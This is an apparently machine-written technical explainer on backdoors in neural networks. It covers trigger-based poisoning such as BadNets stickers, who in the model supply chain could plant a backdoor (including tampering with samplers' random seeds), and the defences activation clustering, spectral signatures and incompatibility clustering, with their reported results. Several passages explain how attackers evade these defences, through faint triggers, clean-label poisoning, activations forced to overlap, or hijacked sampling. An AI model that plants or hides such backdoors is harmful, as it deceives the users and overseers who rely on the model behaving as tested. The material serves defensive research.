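# Activation clustering and neuron pruning against neural backdoors, and why they can miss backdoors in the sampling process

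## What a backdoor is and who could have put it there

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. On other inputs the network behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposed searching the training data for the examples from which the network learned the hidden behaviour. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) proposed switching off the neurons in a trained network that produce the behaviour. Both methods suit attacks that leave traces in the training data or the weights. They may have nothing to examine in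 some later attacks, which are hidden in the random draws a generative model uses to produce text or images.

The standard example is a traffic-sign detector from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They digitally added a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note) to copies of the stop-sign images and changed the labels to "speed limit". They then trained one detector per sticker on the original and altered images. The three detectors classed between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classed it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

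The sticker is the trigger. Each doctored photograph is a poisoned example, a training example that an attacker has altered or mislabelled so that the model learns a backdoor from it. In some attacks, the attacker only alters the image, and an honest annotator then labels it correctly.

Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants, here 90.3% to 94.2%. Guo and colleagues compute it only on inputs from outside the target class, because classifying a speed-limit sign as a speed limit is no evidence that the sticker had an effect. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. In the street-sign experiment, an honestly trained detector reached 90.0%, and the three backdoored ones reached 87.1%, 89.3% and 90.2%. A buyer who tested any of them on ordinary signs would probably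 have accepted it. These averages make the attack look a little better than it was. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which someone with an honestly trained detector for comparison might have noticed.

### Weights, activations and the sampler

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i*, the rule is

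aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where aᵢ stands for the layer's activations, wᵢ for its weights, bᵢ for its biases and φ for the non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's predictions on the training examples come close to the labels. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The last hidden layer is the one just before the output. Its activations are all that the output layer has to work with when it computes a probability for each class.

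A backdoor can leave visible marks in a network's activations. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer (one that scans an image with small filters) of a street-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that responded only when the sticker was present. A defender could therefore try to look for training examples with odd activations, or find the responsible neurons and switch them off. The marks don't always appear in the same layer, though. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, they found filters for the trigger in the first layer, but they found none in the first layer of the street-sign network.

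A classifier outputs probabilities. A generative model also needs a sampler, the code that uses random draws to turn the model's output into a result. Suppose a language model receives the words "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 produces "mat", one from 0.6 to 0.9 produces "sofa", and a higher one produces "moon". Anyone who controls the draw can therefore choose any of the three words without changing the model's probabilities.

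Diffusion image generators instead start with a grid of random numbers, called the starting noise, and remove noise step by step until a picture remains. In both cases, the random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes its whole sequence from one initial number, the seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can reproduce every number.

### Who could insert a backdoor, stage by stage

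*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, includes among the components of an AI system the model, the data, the processes for training, testing and deployment, and the surrounding software. Different people have access to each of these components.

More outsiders can tamper with data collection than with any other stage of building a model. Developers of large models gather much of their training data from the web. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mentions two cheap ways to get poisoned examples into it: changing what a web address serves after a dataset's curators have listed it, and editing a page such as a Wikipedia article shortly before someone takes a snapshot. An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset on a sharing site for others to download, which *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026)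 treats as a realistic scenario.

Insiders could also plant a backdoor, and they need little data or knowledge of the model to do it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face-recognition system with a training set of around 600,000 images. About 50 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 90%. A pair of glasses could serve as the trigger, making the system identify anyone who wore them as the person the attacker had chosen. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models grow, so adding more clean text offers little protection. An attacker at this stage changes the weights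 only indirectly, by altering the training data.

Whoever runs the training has more freedom. Many organisations hand the job to a contractor or a cloud service because they lack the computing power. Such a trainer can add poisoned examples, change the error measure that training minimises, or write the weights by hand. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer supplies a dataset, receives trained weights, and checks their accuracy on examples that the trainer has never seen. A backdoored network is designed to pass this check. Searching the customer's own copy of the dataset may also reveal nothing, since the trainer has no reason to send back the poisoned examples it added.

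The next stage is publication. A model provider, the party that trains or publishes a model, puts a file of weights on a public site, and others download it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes, reasonably, that whoever distributes such a file controls every number in it. A third party could also swap the file on the way to the user. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but it only works if people check it. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks, and found 22 linked entries with no hash at all. One well-liked model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this. (They suspected a forgetful author and not an attack.)

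According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, now offers signatures and automated scanning, but few publishers use them and no common standard for checking a model's integrity exists across platforms. A valid signature proves only that the file came unaltered from its publisher, so a model that the publisher backdoored would still pass the signature check.

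Adapting a downloaded network to a new task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, while a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Multiplying the weights feeding the trigger's neurons by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. This test was fairly easy for the attacker because the retraining didn't change the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger's neurons.

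The host is the party that runs a model and its sampler for users, and it may also be the provider. Its serving code depends on many software packages written by others, and an attacker who tampers with one of them can reach the random number generator. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes such an attack on the choice of tokens, and *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes one on the starting noise of image generators. Neither attack alters the weights. A host could make the same change deliberately or install it without knowing.

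An attacker can also change the weights while the model is running. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks in which flipping a single bit during deployment is enough to implant or activate a backdoor, so a clean published file does not guarantee clean weights in the host's memory. The survey's category for attacks at the time of use covers triggers that an attacker adds to the model's input, but not tampering with random draws.

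Finally, the host can use ordinary code to edit or replace the output after sampling and before the user sees it, and can set that code to act only when a certain phrase appears in the request. To the user, this looks the same as a backdoor in the model, even though the data, weights and sampler are clean.

### The provider as victim and as suspect

A model provider can be the victim of a backdoor attack or the attacker. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which concerns AI agents, covers both cases. In one, an attacker poses as a data supplier, and a developer unknowingly trains on the poisoned data. In the other, the model provider is the attacker and releases weights that already contain the backdoor.

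A provider that is a victim has every reason to look for the backdoor and is best placed to find it, because it holds the training data, the training records and the weights. Guo and colleagues limit defences that inspect the training set to this situation, in which outsiders control part of the data but an honest party trains the model. When the trainer is the attacker, the defender is the eventual user, who can test the model and perhaps inspect its internals but cannot count on seeing the training data. The provider could delete the poisoned examples before sharing the dataset, so a clean result from its own activation clustering would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, even if the provider ran the method correctly.

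How much a user can do without the provider's help depends on what the user receives. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) considers someone who downloads an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. This person has the weights of both and can try any input, but does not have the training data. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that customers of a proprietary model see neither the weights nor the computation, so they cannot confirm that the provider trained the model as agreed or that an answer came from it. Jin and colleagues insist on checking both training and inference, because a provider who trains a model faithfully can still misbehave when running it.

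### Three meanings of "sampling"

The phrase "a backdoor in the sampling process" is ambiguous, because random draws occur at three points in the pipeline:

- During training, software draws the initial weights at random and picks batches of examples in random order. An attacker can bias these draws, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a way of drawing random-looking weights around a secret pattern.
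- When an image generator starts work, the sampler draws the starting noise.
- When a language model writes, the sampler draws each token from the model's probabilities.

If an attacker tampers with the random draws during training, the resulting backdoor is in the weights, where a defender can at least look for it, even if no training example was poisoned. Tampering with the noise or the token draws at serving time can leave both the training data and the weights untouched. An attacker can also combine the two by training an image generator to react to one special noise pattern, which puts the backdoor in the weights and makes the noise its trigger.

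A defence can therefore work as designed and still miss a backdoor if the backdoor is not in the artefacts it examines, whether those are training examples, activations, weights, serving code or outputs.

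## How activation clustering finds poisoned training examples

To use activation clustering, a defender trains a network on data that may contain poisoned examples, records the activations each example produces, and checks whether the activations for any class fall into two distinct groups. Bryant Chen and seven co-authors described the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They knew of no earlier method that could find poisoned examples and repair the network without trusted data.

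### Why poisoned and genuine examples should separate

Activation clustering is meant to detect attacks that have a source class and a target class. In the street-sign attack, stop signs are the source class and speed-limit signs are the target class, so the training examples labeled as speed limits include both genuine speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers.

A backdoored network classifies both genuine speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but it responds to different features in each case. In the genuine signs, it detects features that it has learned to associate with speed limits, while in the stickered signs it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The activations should therefore differ even though the output is the same.

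According to the researchers, this difference survives as far as the last hidden layer, just before the output layer, because the attacker needs the backdoor to leave clean accuracy intact. The network must therefore still distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs. A stickered stop sign is mostly a stop sign, so its activations should lie somewhere near those of other stop signs. Training gives the network no similar reason to separate one kind of speed-limit sign from another, because they all have the same label.

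They offered this as a hypothesis and supported it with a plot. The plot came from an experiment that merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The poisoned digits lay close to genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much harder to tell apart from one another. This fits the hypothesis, but a three-dimensional plot of one class is fairly weak evidence.

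### From activations to two groups

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and save the activations of the last hidden layer as one long row of numbers.
3. Sort the rows by class.
4. Within each class, compress every row to about ten numbers with independent component analysis.
5. Within each class, split the compressed rows into two groups with k-means.

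The defender trains the network on the suspect data because a backdoor's traces can appear in the activations only after the network has learned it. They don't deploy the network until the search and any repair are complete.

The researchers used only the last hidden layer because this improved detection on the handwritten digits. Earlier layers respond to simple visual features, which are less likely to indicate poisoning and may only add noise.

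The paper sorts the rows by their dataset label in its text, but by the trained network's predicted class in its pseudocode. The two agree for most examples, since a backdoored network gives a poisoned stop sign the label that the attacker chose. They differ when the network has failed to learn a poisoned example. Sorting by label then leaves that example among the speed limits, where it might stand out, while sorting by prediction puts it among the stop signs.

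The compression is necessary because k-means relies on distances. A row may contain many numbers, and with that many dimensions the nearest and farthest points tend to be almost equally far away. Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual remedy, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the values are as statistically independent of one another as possible. ICA worked better in the researchers' tests. They didn't explain why, but one possibility is that a small poisoned group adds little to the total variation, so PCA may discard the direction in which it stands out. Compressing each row to six, ten or fourteen numbers gave almost the same results.

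The choice of ICA may not be critical. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) used PCA for handwritten digits in IBM's patent on the method, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, and still reported an accuracy above 99%. The implementation in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also uses PCA (*defense.ac*).

The k-means procedure starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each row to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If zᵢ is the compressed row for example i, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of groups G₁ and G₂, the procedure tries to make this sum as small as possible:

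Σ_{i in G₁} ‖zᵢ − μ₁‖² + Σ_{i in G₂} ‖zᵢ − μ₂‖².

The researchers also tried three other clustering methods (DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation) and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

### Deciding whether a group is poisoned

With k = 2, k-means always returns two groups, so a split alone is not evidence of poisoning. The paper proposes three tests to distinguish a poisoned group from an ordinary one.

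Suppose a class contains 1,000 images labelled "speed limit", of which 150 are altered stop signs, and k-means splits the class into groups of 849 and 151. Also suppose a second class contains 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, and k-means splits it into groups of 520 and 480.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a suspect group, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their own label, and let p be the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the group as genuine if l/p is above a threshold and as poisoned if it is below. The paper recommends a default threshold of 1.

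Suppose the defender removes the group of 151 images. The new network classifies 6 of them as speed limits, 140 as stop signs and 5 as something else, so l/p = 6/140, or about 0.04. Its training data contained almost no stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit", so it never learned to associate the sticker with that label. The result also identifies stop signs as the source class, which the defender needs to know to repair the network.

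If the defender removes the 480 images from the clean class, the new network still learns what a sign of that class looks like from the other 520. It might assign 450 of the removed images to their own class and 15 to the next most common one, so l/p would be 30.

Exclusionary reclassification depends on poisoned examples having the wrong label, since a correctly labelled one would be assigned to its own class. It also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train at least one more network.

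Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes almost no computation. In the experiments, k-means put poisoned and genuine examples in different groups more than 99% of the time, so the smaller group's share of the class was about the same as the poisoned share. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of any class could flag every group below that size. This rule would flag the group of 151 (15.1%) but not the group of 480 (48%). The defender has to set the 20% limit using information from outside the method, such as how many images each supplier contributed.

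The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed the underlying measure, which compares how tight a cluster is with how well it separates from the others. For example i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of its own group and b(i) the average distance to the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

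An example at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 5 from the other scores 0.6. An example with distances of 4 and 4.4 scores about 0.09. The score for a class is the average over its examples and can range from −1 to 1.

A low score suggests that the class is one group that k-means has split in two. A high score suggests two real groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned, assuming that the attacker cannot have poisoned more than half of the class. The researchers suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but preferred to set it from the scores of clean data when a trusted set is available. The test therefore works best with trusted data, which the method is meant not to require.

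A person can check the result before acting on it. For images, the researchers proposed viewing a mosaic of small copies of every picture in a group, or a single average picture. The mosaic for one group labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with yellow notes on them. For text, they listed the main topics in each group. In a set of film reviews labelled negative, the topics for the larger group of 4,798 reviews included words such as "bad" and "dull", while those for the smaller group of 479 included "good", "fun" and "travelerthehors", a shortened form of the trigger.

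### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

The researchers tested the method on three datasets:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. They labelled each poisoned digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0.
- **US road signs (LISA).** They cut the signs out of video frames, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes. They then placed an image like a Post-it note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits.
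- **Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.** They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them as negative.

In each case they first checked that the backdoor worked. They then compressed each example's activations to ten numbers, grouped the examples with k-means, and used exclusionary reclassification to decide which groups were poisoned.

They reported accuracy, the share of training examples that the method correctly sorted as poisoned or genuine. Accuracy can mislead when poisoned examples are rare. If 10% of a class is poisoned, a method that flags nothing scores 90%. They therefore also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. A method that flags nothing has an F1 score of 0. If the group of 151 in the invented example contained 149 altered stop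 signs and 2 genuine speed-limit signs, accuracy would be 99.7% and the F1 score 99.0%.

On the handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering reached an accuracy of 99.97% and an F1 score of 99.96%. The worst class, the digit 0, had an F1 score of 99.83%. Poisoning 15% or 33% of the data gave nearly identical results.

The researchers also ran the same clustering on the raw pixels to test whether the activations were necessary. At 10% poisoning, this gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%, and the F1 score was below 1% for four of the ten digits. At 33% poisoning, accuracy rose to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.4%. The activations therefore help most when the poisoned group is small.

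Detection was perfect on the road signs at poison rates of 33% and 15%, and on the film reviews at 10%. In the road-sign experiment, the researchers couldn't get a backdoor to work when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned, so they couldn't test detection of attacks that succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

IBM's patent reports a worse result on road signs, for a network that first finds the signs in a larger picture and then classifies them. The method caught every poisoned example but also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The patent doesn't explain why this result differs from the paper's perfect score, though the more complicated network could be part of the reason.

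#### Mixed classes and several sources of poison

Real classes often contain natural subgroups, and k-means could split a class by subgroup, leaving the poisoned examples mixed in with genuine ones. If the poisoned examples come from several source classes, k-means might instead separate one kind of poison from another.

The researchers tested both possibilities with the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s. Adding poisoned 6s gave an accuracy of 99.93%, and adding poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s together gave 99.9%, with an F1 score of 99.68%. They also labelled poisoned 7s, 8s and 9s as 0, which gave accuracies of 99.97% and 99.98% in two versions of the test. For the road signs, they added altered stop and speed limit signs to the warning class, which already included signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, dips and traffic lights. Accuracy and F1 score were both 100%.

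These results are encouraging, but the paper describes only one kind of trigger for each dataset. "Multiple backdoors" in these tests means that one trigger moved several source classes into a target class. An attacker could use several unrelated triggers, and two groups might not be enough to separate them all from the genuine examples.

#### How the three tests compared

The researchers compared the tests by applying all of them to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Poisoned examples made up 15% of each poisoned digit class and of the speed-limit class, 30% of the warning class, and about 9% of the negative reviews. The class "7+" combines the 7s, 8s and 9s. Each cell gives the poisoned value followed by the clean value.

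| Class | l/p | Smaller group | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01 / 6.49 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0 / 9.40 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
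| Speed limits | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification did best. Its default threshold of 1 separated all ten poisoned classes from all ten clean ones, and any threshold between 0.13 and 3.54 would have done the same.

Some of the published ratios don't match the percentages printed beside them. For the poisoned speed limits, the retrained network classified 0% of the removed group as speed limits and 45% as stop signs, which would give a ratio near 0, not the published 0.13. The errors are too small to change any verdict. But the network classified fewer than half of these images as stop signs, their source class, so the test may identify the source less reliably than it identifies the poison.

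Group size works well here if the defender knows roughly how much poison to expect. Flagging classes whose smaller group holds less than 15% of the examples catches nine of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but misses the poisoned class of warning signs. Raising the limit to a third catches all ten, but also flags the clean digit 4 and the clean 7+ class, both of which split 70 to 30.

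The silhouette score is the weakest of the three. A threshold of 0.12 catches eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.10 catches nine but also flags three clean classes. The paper reports that a class consistently scored higher when poisoned than when clean, but it lists 0.09 for the warning-sign class in both cases. The researchers also tried the gap statistic, another way to judge whether one group or two fits better, with little success.

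Software versions of the method don't always use the test that performed best. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes IBM's open-source version, which offered checks of the groups' sizes, the distance between them and how tightly each is clustered. The toolbox's current documentation lists a threshold for exclusionary reclassification as an optional setting with no default value.

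Another software library, TrojanVision, implements the method as *training_filtering*, which combines the size and silhouette tests. By default, it flags a group that holds less than 35% of its class, but only if the silhouette score is above 0.1. Applied to the figures in the table, these settings would miss the poisoned warning signs and wrongly flag the clean 7+ class. The poisoned digit 2 might or might not be flagged, because its score of 0.10 is right at the threshold. The default settings may therefore give noticeably worse results than the paper's headline figures suggest.

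### Repairing the network

Finding the poisoned examples doesn't remove the backdoor from a network that has already learned from them. The defender can delete the examples and retrain the network from scratch. The researchers proposed a faster repair: give the poisoned examples their correct source label and continue training the existing network on them. For example, the defender would change the label of a stickered stop sign from "speed limit" to "stop sign", so that further training teaches the network to classify it correctly.

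One test of this repair used a digit network with 33% of its training data poisoned. Before the repair, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images was between 31.3% and 35.2% for every digit. Afterwards it was between 0% and 1.6%, and the average fell from 33.3% to 0.7%. The initial average suggests that about a third of the test images carried the trigger and that the network misclassified nearly all of them. If so, the error rate on triggered images after the repair was at most about 5% for any digit.

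The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, and used only the relabelled examples. Training from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. Each repair epoch also covered fewer examples, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in epochs.

IBM's patent adds a way to check the repair. It suggests training further on 80% of the relabelled examples and testing on the other 20%. If the test error rate is still too high, training continues.

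False alarms do more harm when the defender relabels flagged examples than when the defender deletes them. Suppose the method flags 10% of the genuine speed-limit signs, as it did in the patent's road-sign test. Deleting them would lose some useful data, but relabelling them would teach the network that real speed-limit signs are stop signs. A defender who plans to relabel therefore has good reason to look at the flagged images first. The paper reports relabelling only for handwritten digits, where detection was almost perfect, so this problem had little chance to appear.

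### What the method needs

The defender needs the complete labelled training set and a network whose activations they can record. They don't need any examples known to be clean, which was an advantage over the alternatives of the time. According to the paper, earlier defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted examples for the handwritten digits, and fine-pruning, a contemporary method that removes neurons, also needed a trusted set.

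Poisoned examples must also be a minority within each class for the size and silhouette tests to point to the right group. The share within a class can be very different from the share of the whole dataset, and Guo and colleagues define a separate class poisoning ratio for this reason:

βₖ = (poisoned examples in class k) / (all examples in class k).

If the invented dataset had five classes of 1,000 images each, its 150 altered stop signs would make up 3% of the dataset but 15% of the speed-limit class. Activation clustering examines each class separately, so the 15% is the relevant share. An attacker who poisons a tiny part of a large dataset may therefore still leave a visible group if the target class is small.

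The method is also built for classifiers. It compares examples within each class, so it needs a fixed set of classes. In the text experiment, these were positive and negative reviews. Ordinary text for training a language model has no such labels, so a defender would first have to find another way to divide it.

Finally, the paper assumes that the attacker can change or mislabel some of the training data but cannot tamper with the training process or the finished model. This covers a dishonest data curator, a crowd worker or a compromised data source, but not a dishonest contractor who trains the network. The paper's introduction also mentions people who build on models trained by others, but the method can help them only if they receive the data that the trainer actually used.

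The researchers thought that, within these limits, an attacker would struggle to evade the method. The attacker would have to make poisoned examples whose activations resembled those of the target class, without control over the network's design or training settings. Small, carefully computed changes to the images might achieve this, but the network might then memorise those images, and the backdoor might not work on new ones. The attacker could add similar changes to every image at the time of use, but would then lose the convenience of a simple trigger such as a Post-it note. The researchers saw no obvious way around the defence and said the question needed more work. The toolbox's documentation now includes a warning about the method's limitations and a reference to a later paper on the subject.

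## When clustering misses poisoned examples

Activation clustering works when the data come in classes, poisoned examples have the wrong label, their activations are distinct from those of genuine examples, and clean classes split less neatly than poisoned ones. Any of these conditions can fail, sometimes just because the attacker chose a faint trigger.

### When poisoned and genuine activations overlap

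The original tests on road signs used an easily visible trigger. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tested much fainter ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. One trigger was a chessboard pattern that brightened every other pixel by 2 steps on a scale of 255. Others were a small cross, a square, and four scattered pixels. The researchers combined six triggers with one, three or nine source classes to make 18 attacks. In each attack, poisoned images made up about a tenth of the target class.

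They trained two versions of ResNet, a common design for image networks. The wide version had 512 filters in each of its last layers, and the compact version had 64. Both learned every backdoor, with attack success rates from 86.1% to 99.9%.

The researchers then gave activation clustering the target class, so it only had to separate the images within that class. On the wide network, it caught between 79% and 99% of the poisoned images, and in 14 of the 18 attacks it flagged fewer than 1% of the genuine ones. On the compact network, it caught between 23% and 96%, and in 16 attacks it flagged more than 20% of the genuine images. Against the chessboard with nine source classes, it did worse than random selection, flagging 23.0% of the poisoned images and 41.7% of the genuine ones.

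In plots of the compact network's activations, poisoned images lay among genuine ones. K-means therefore probably split the class along some natural difference, such as whether a truck was seen from the front or the side. The original paper had tested mixed classes and found no such problem, but its poisoned digits lay far from the genuine ones.

A backdoor can survive retraining even if clustering misses only a few poisoned images. On the wide network, activation clustering removed 83.2% of the 500 images with the cross, but the remaining 84 still produced an attack success rate of 92.7% after retraining. It removed a smaller share of the images with the four scattered pixels, 78.6%, yet retraining lowered the rate to 5.5%. On the compact network, retraining brought the rate below 3% in nine attacks and left it above 30% in the other nine.

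#### Spectral signatures and Gaussian mixtures

Tran, Li and Madry proposed an alternative called spectral signatures in 2018. It gives each example a score instead of sorting the class into two groups. Let aᵢ be the row of activations for example i, and let ā be the average row for its class. The defender subtracts ā from every row and finds the direction v along which the results vary most, known as the top singular direction. The score is

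τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)².

Suppose a class has 900 genuine examples at position 0 along v, the direction in which the class varies most, and 100 poisoned examples at position 10. The average position is 1. Each example's score is its squared distance from that average, so genuine examples score 1 and poisoned examples score 81. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison causes the largest variation in the class. If ordinary differences between images cause more, v will reflect those differences, and unusual but genuine images may get the highest scores.

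In 2019, Xiang and his co-authors proposed another alternative, cluster impurity. It models each class as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters, so poisoned examples can have their own cluster. The defender then blurs the images in each cluster. Blurring tends to destroy a faint trigger, so a cluster in which many predictions change is probably poisoned.

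The table shows the 2020 results for three of the triggers, each with three source classes. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images the method caught, then the share of genuine target-class images it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger and network | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, wide | 98.3% / 0% | 99.7% / 8.4% | none found |
| Chessboard, compact | 61.2% / 36.1% | 39.2% / 15.7% | 89.7% / 1.9% |
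| Cross, wide | 87.2% / 27.2% | 68.2% / 12.2% | none found |
| Cross, compact | 61.8% / 43.4% | 16.5% / 18.4% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Square, wide | 96.3% / 0% | 99.7% / 8.4% | none found |
| Square, compact | 90.0% / 0% | 86.7% / 9.9% | 99.0% / 0% |

Spectral signatures caught more poisoned images than activation clustering in 12 of the 18 attacks on the wide network, but in only one on the compact network. The method also requires the number of examples to remove as an input. The researchers set this to 1,000 when at most 600 images were poisoned, so even with a perfect ranking it would have removed at least 8% of the genuine images.

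The Gaussian mixture did best on the compact network, although it flagged about half of the genuine images when the trigger was the four scattered pixels. It found no poisoned images on the wide network. A single Gaussian needs more than 130,000 parameters in the wide network's 512 dimensions, compared with about 2,100 in the compact network's 64, and the target class had fewer than 6,000 images. The criterion for choosing the number of clusters penalises extra parameters, so it always selected one cluster on the wide network.

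Xiang and colleagues' new defence searches for a small pattern that makes the network classify images of one class as another when added, and that changes its prediction for some target-class images when subtracted. It then removes those target-class images. It detected all 18 attacks on both networks with one false alarm, and after retraining no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. The triggers suited this defence because each was a small change added to the pixels, unlike a sticker that covers part of a sign. But the researchers also helped the older methods by revealing the target class, so their failures are fairly convincing.

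An attacker who also controls training can completely remove the separation between poisoned and genuine examples by choosing a loss function that is lower when their activations are similar.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies altered images but the honest trainer labels them. The attacker might take photographs of speed-limit signs, make small calculated changes that hide the features a network would normally use, and add a sticker. An annotator still sees a speed-limit sign and labels it correctly. The sticker is easier to learn than the hidden features, so the network learns to associate the sticker with speed-limit signs. Putting the sticker on a stop sign can then trigger the backdoor and make the network classify it as a speed-limit sign.

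Exclusionary reclassification would usually accept these examples as genuine, because their labels are correct. It might still catch them if the calculated changes also make the newly trained network misclassify them, but a defender can't count on that. Relabelling doesn't help either, since the labels are already correct.

The grouping itself also becomes less reliable, because altered speed-limit signs don't contain the stop-sign features that help stickered stop signs stand out.

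Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, proposed grouping examples by what a network can learn from them. They call two sets incompatible if training on one doesn't improve performance on the other. To make this precise, let ε(S | T; α) be the average error on set S of networks trained on a random fraction α of S and T combined, and let ε(S; α) be the error when they train on a fraction of S alone. T is incompatible with S if

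ε(S | T; α) ≥ ε(S; α).

Suppose networks trained on a quarter of the genuine speed-limit signs misclassify 5% of all the genuine ones. If adding poisoned signs to the training data does not lower this error rate, the poisoned signs are incompatible with the genuine ones.

The researchers proved that, if a dataset consists of two completely incompatible populations, the smallest subset with the lowest error of this kind comes from only one of them. Testing every subset would take far too long, so their algorithm approximates the search:

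1. Train a network on a random sample of the data.
2. Score every example and keep those with the lowest error.
3. Repeat with a smaller selection each time, until a small and consistent subset remains.
4. Set that subset aside and start again on the rest.

The defender then trains one network on each subset. A network votes for another subset if it classifies more than half of that subset correctly, and its vote is weighted by the number of examples it trained on. The defender keeps the subsets that receive votes representing more than half of the data, so the method requires clean examples to be in the majority.

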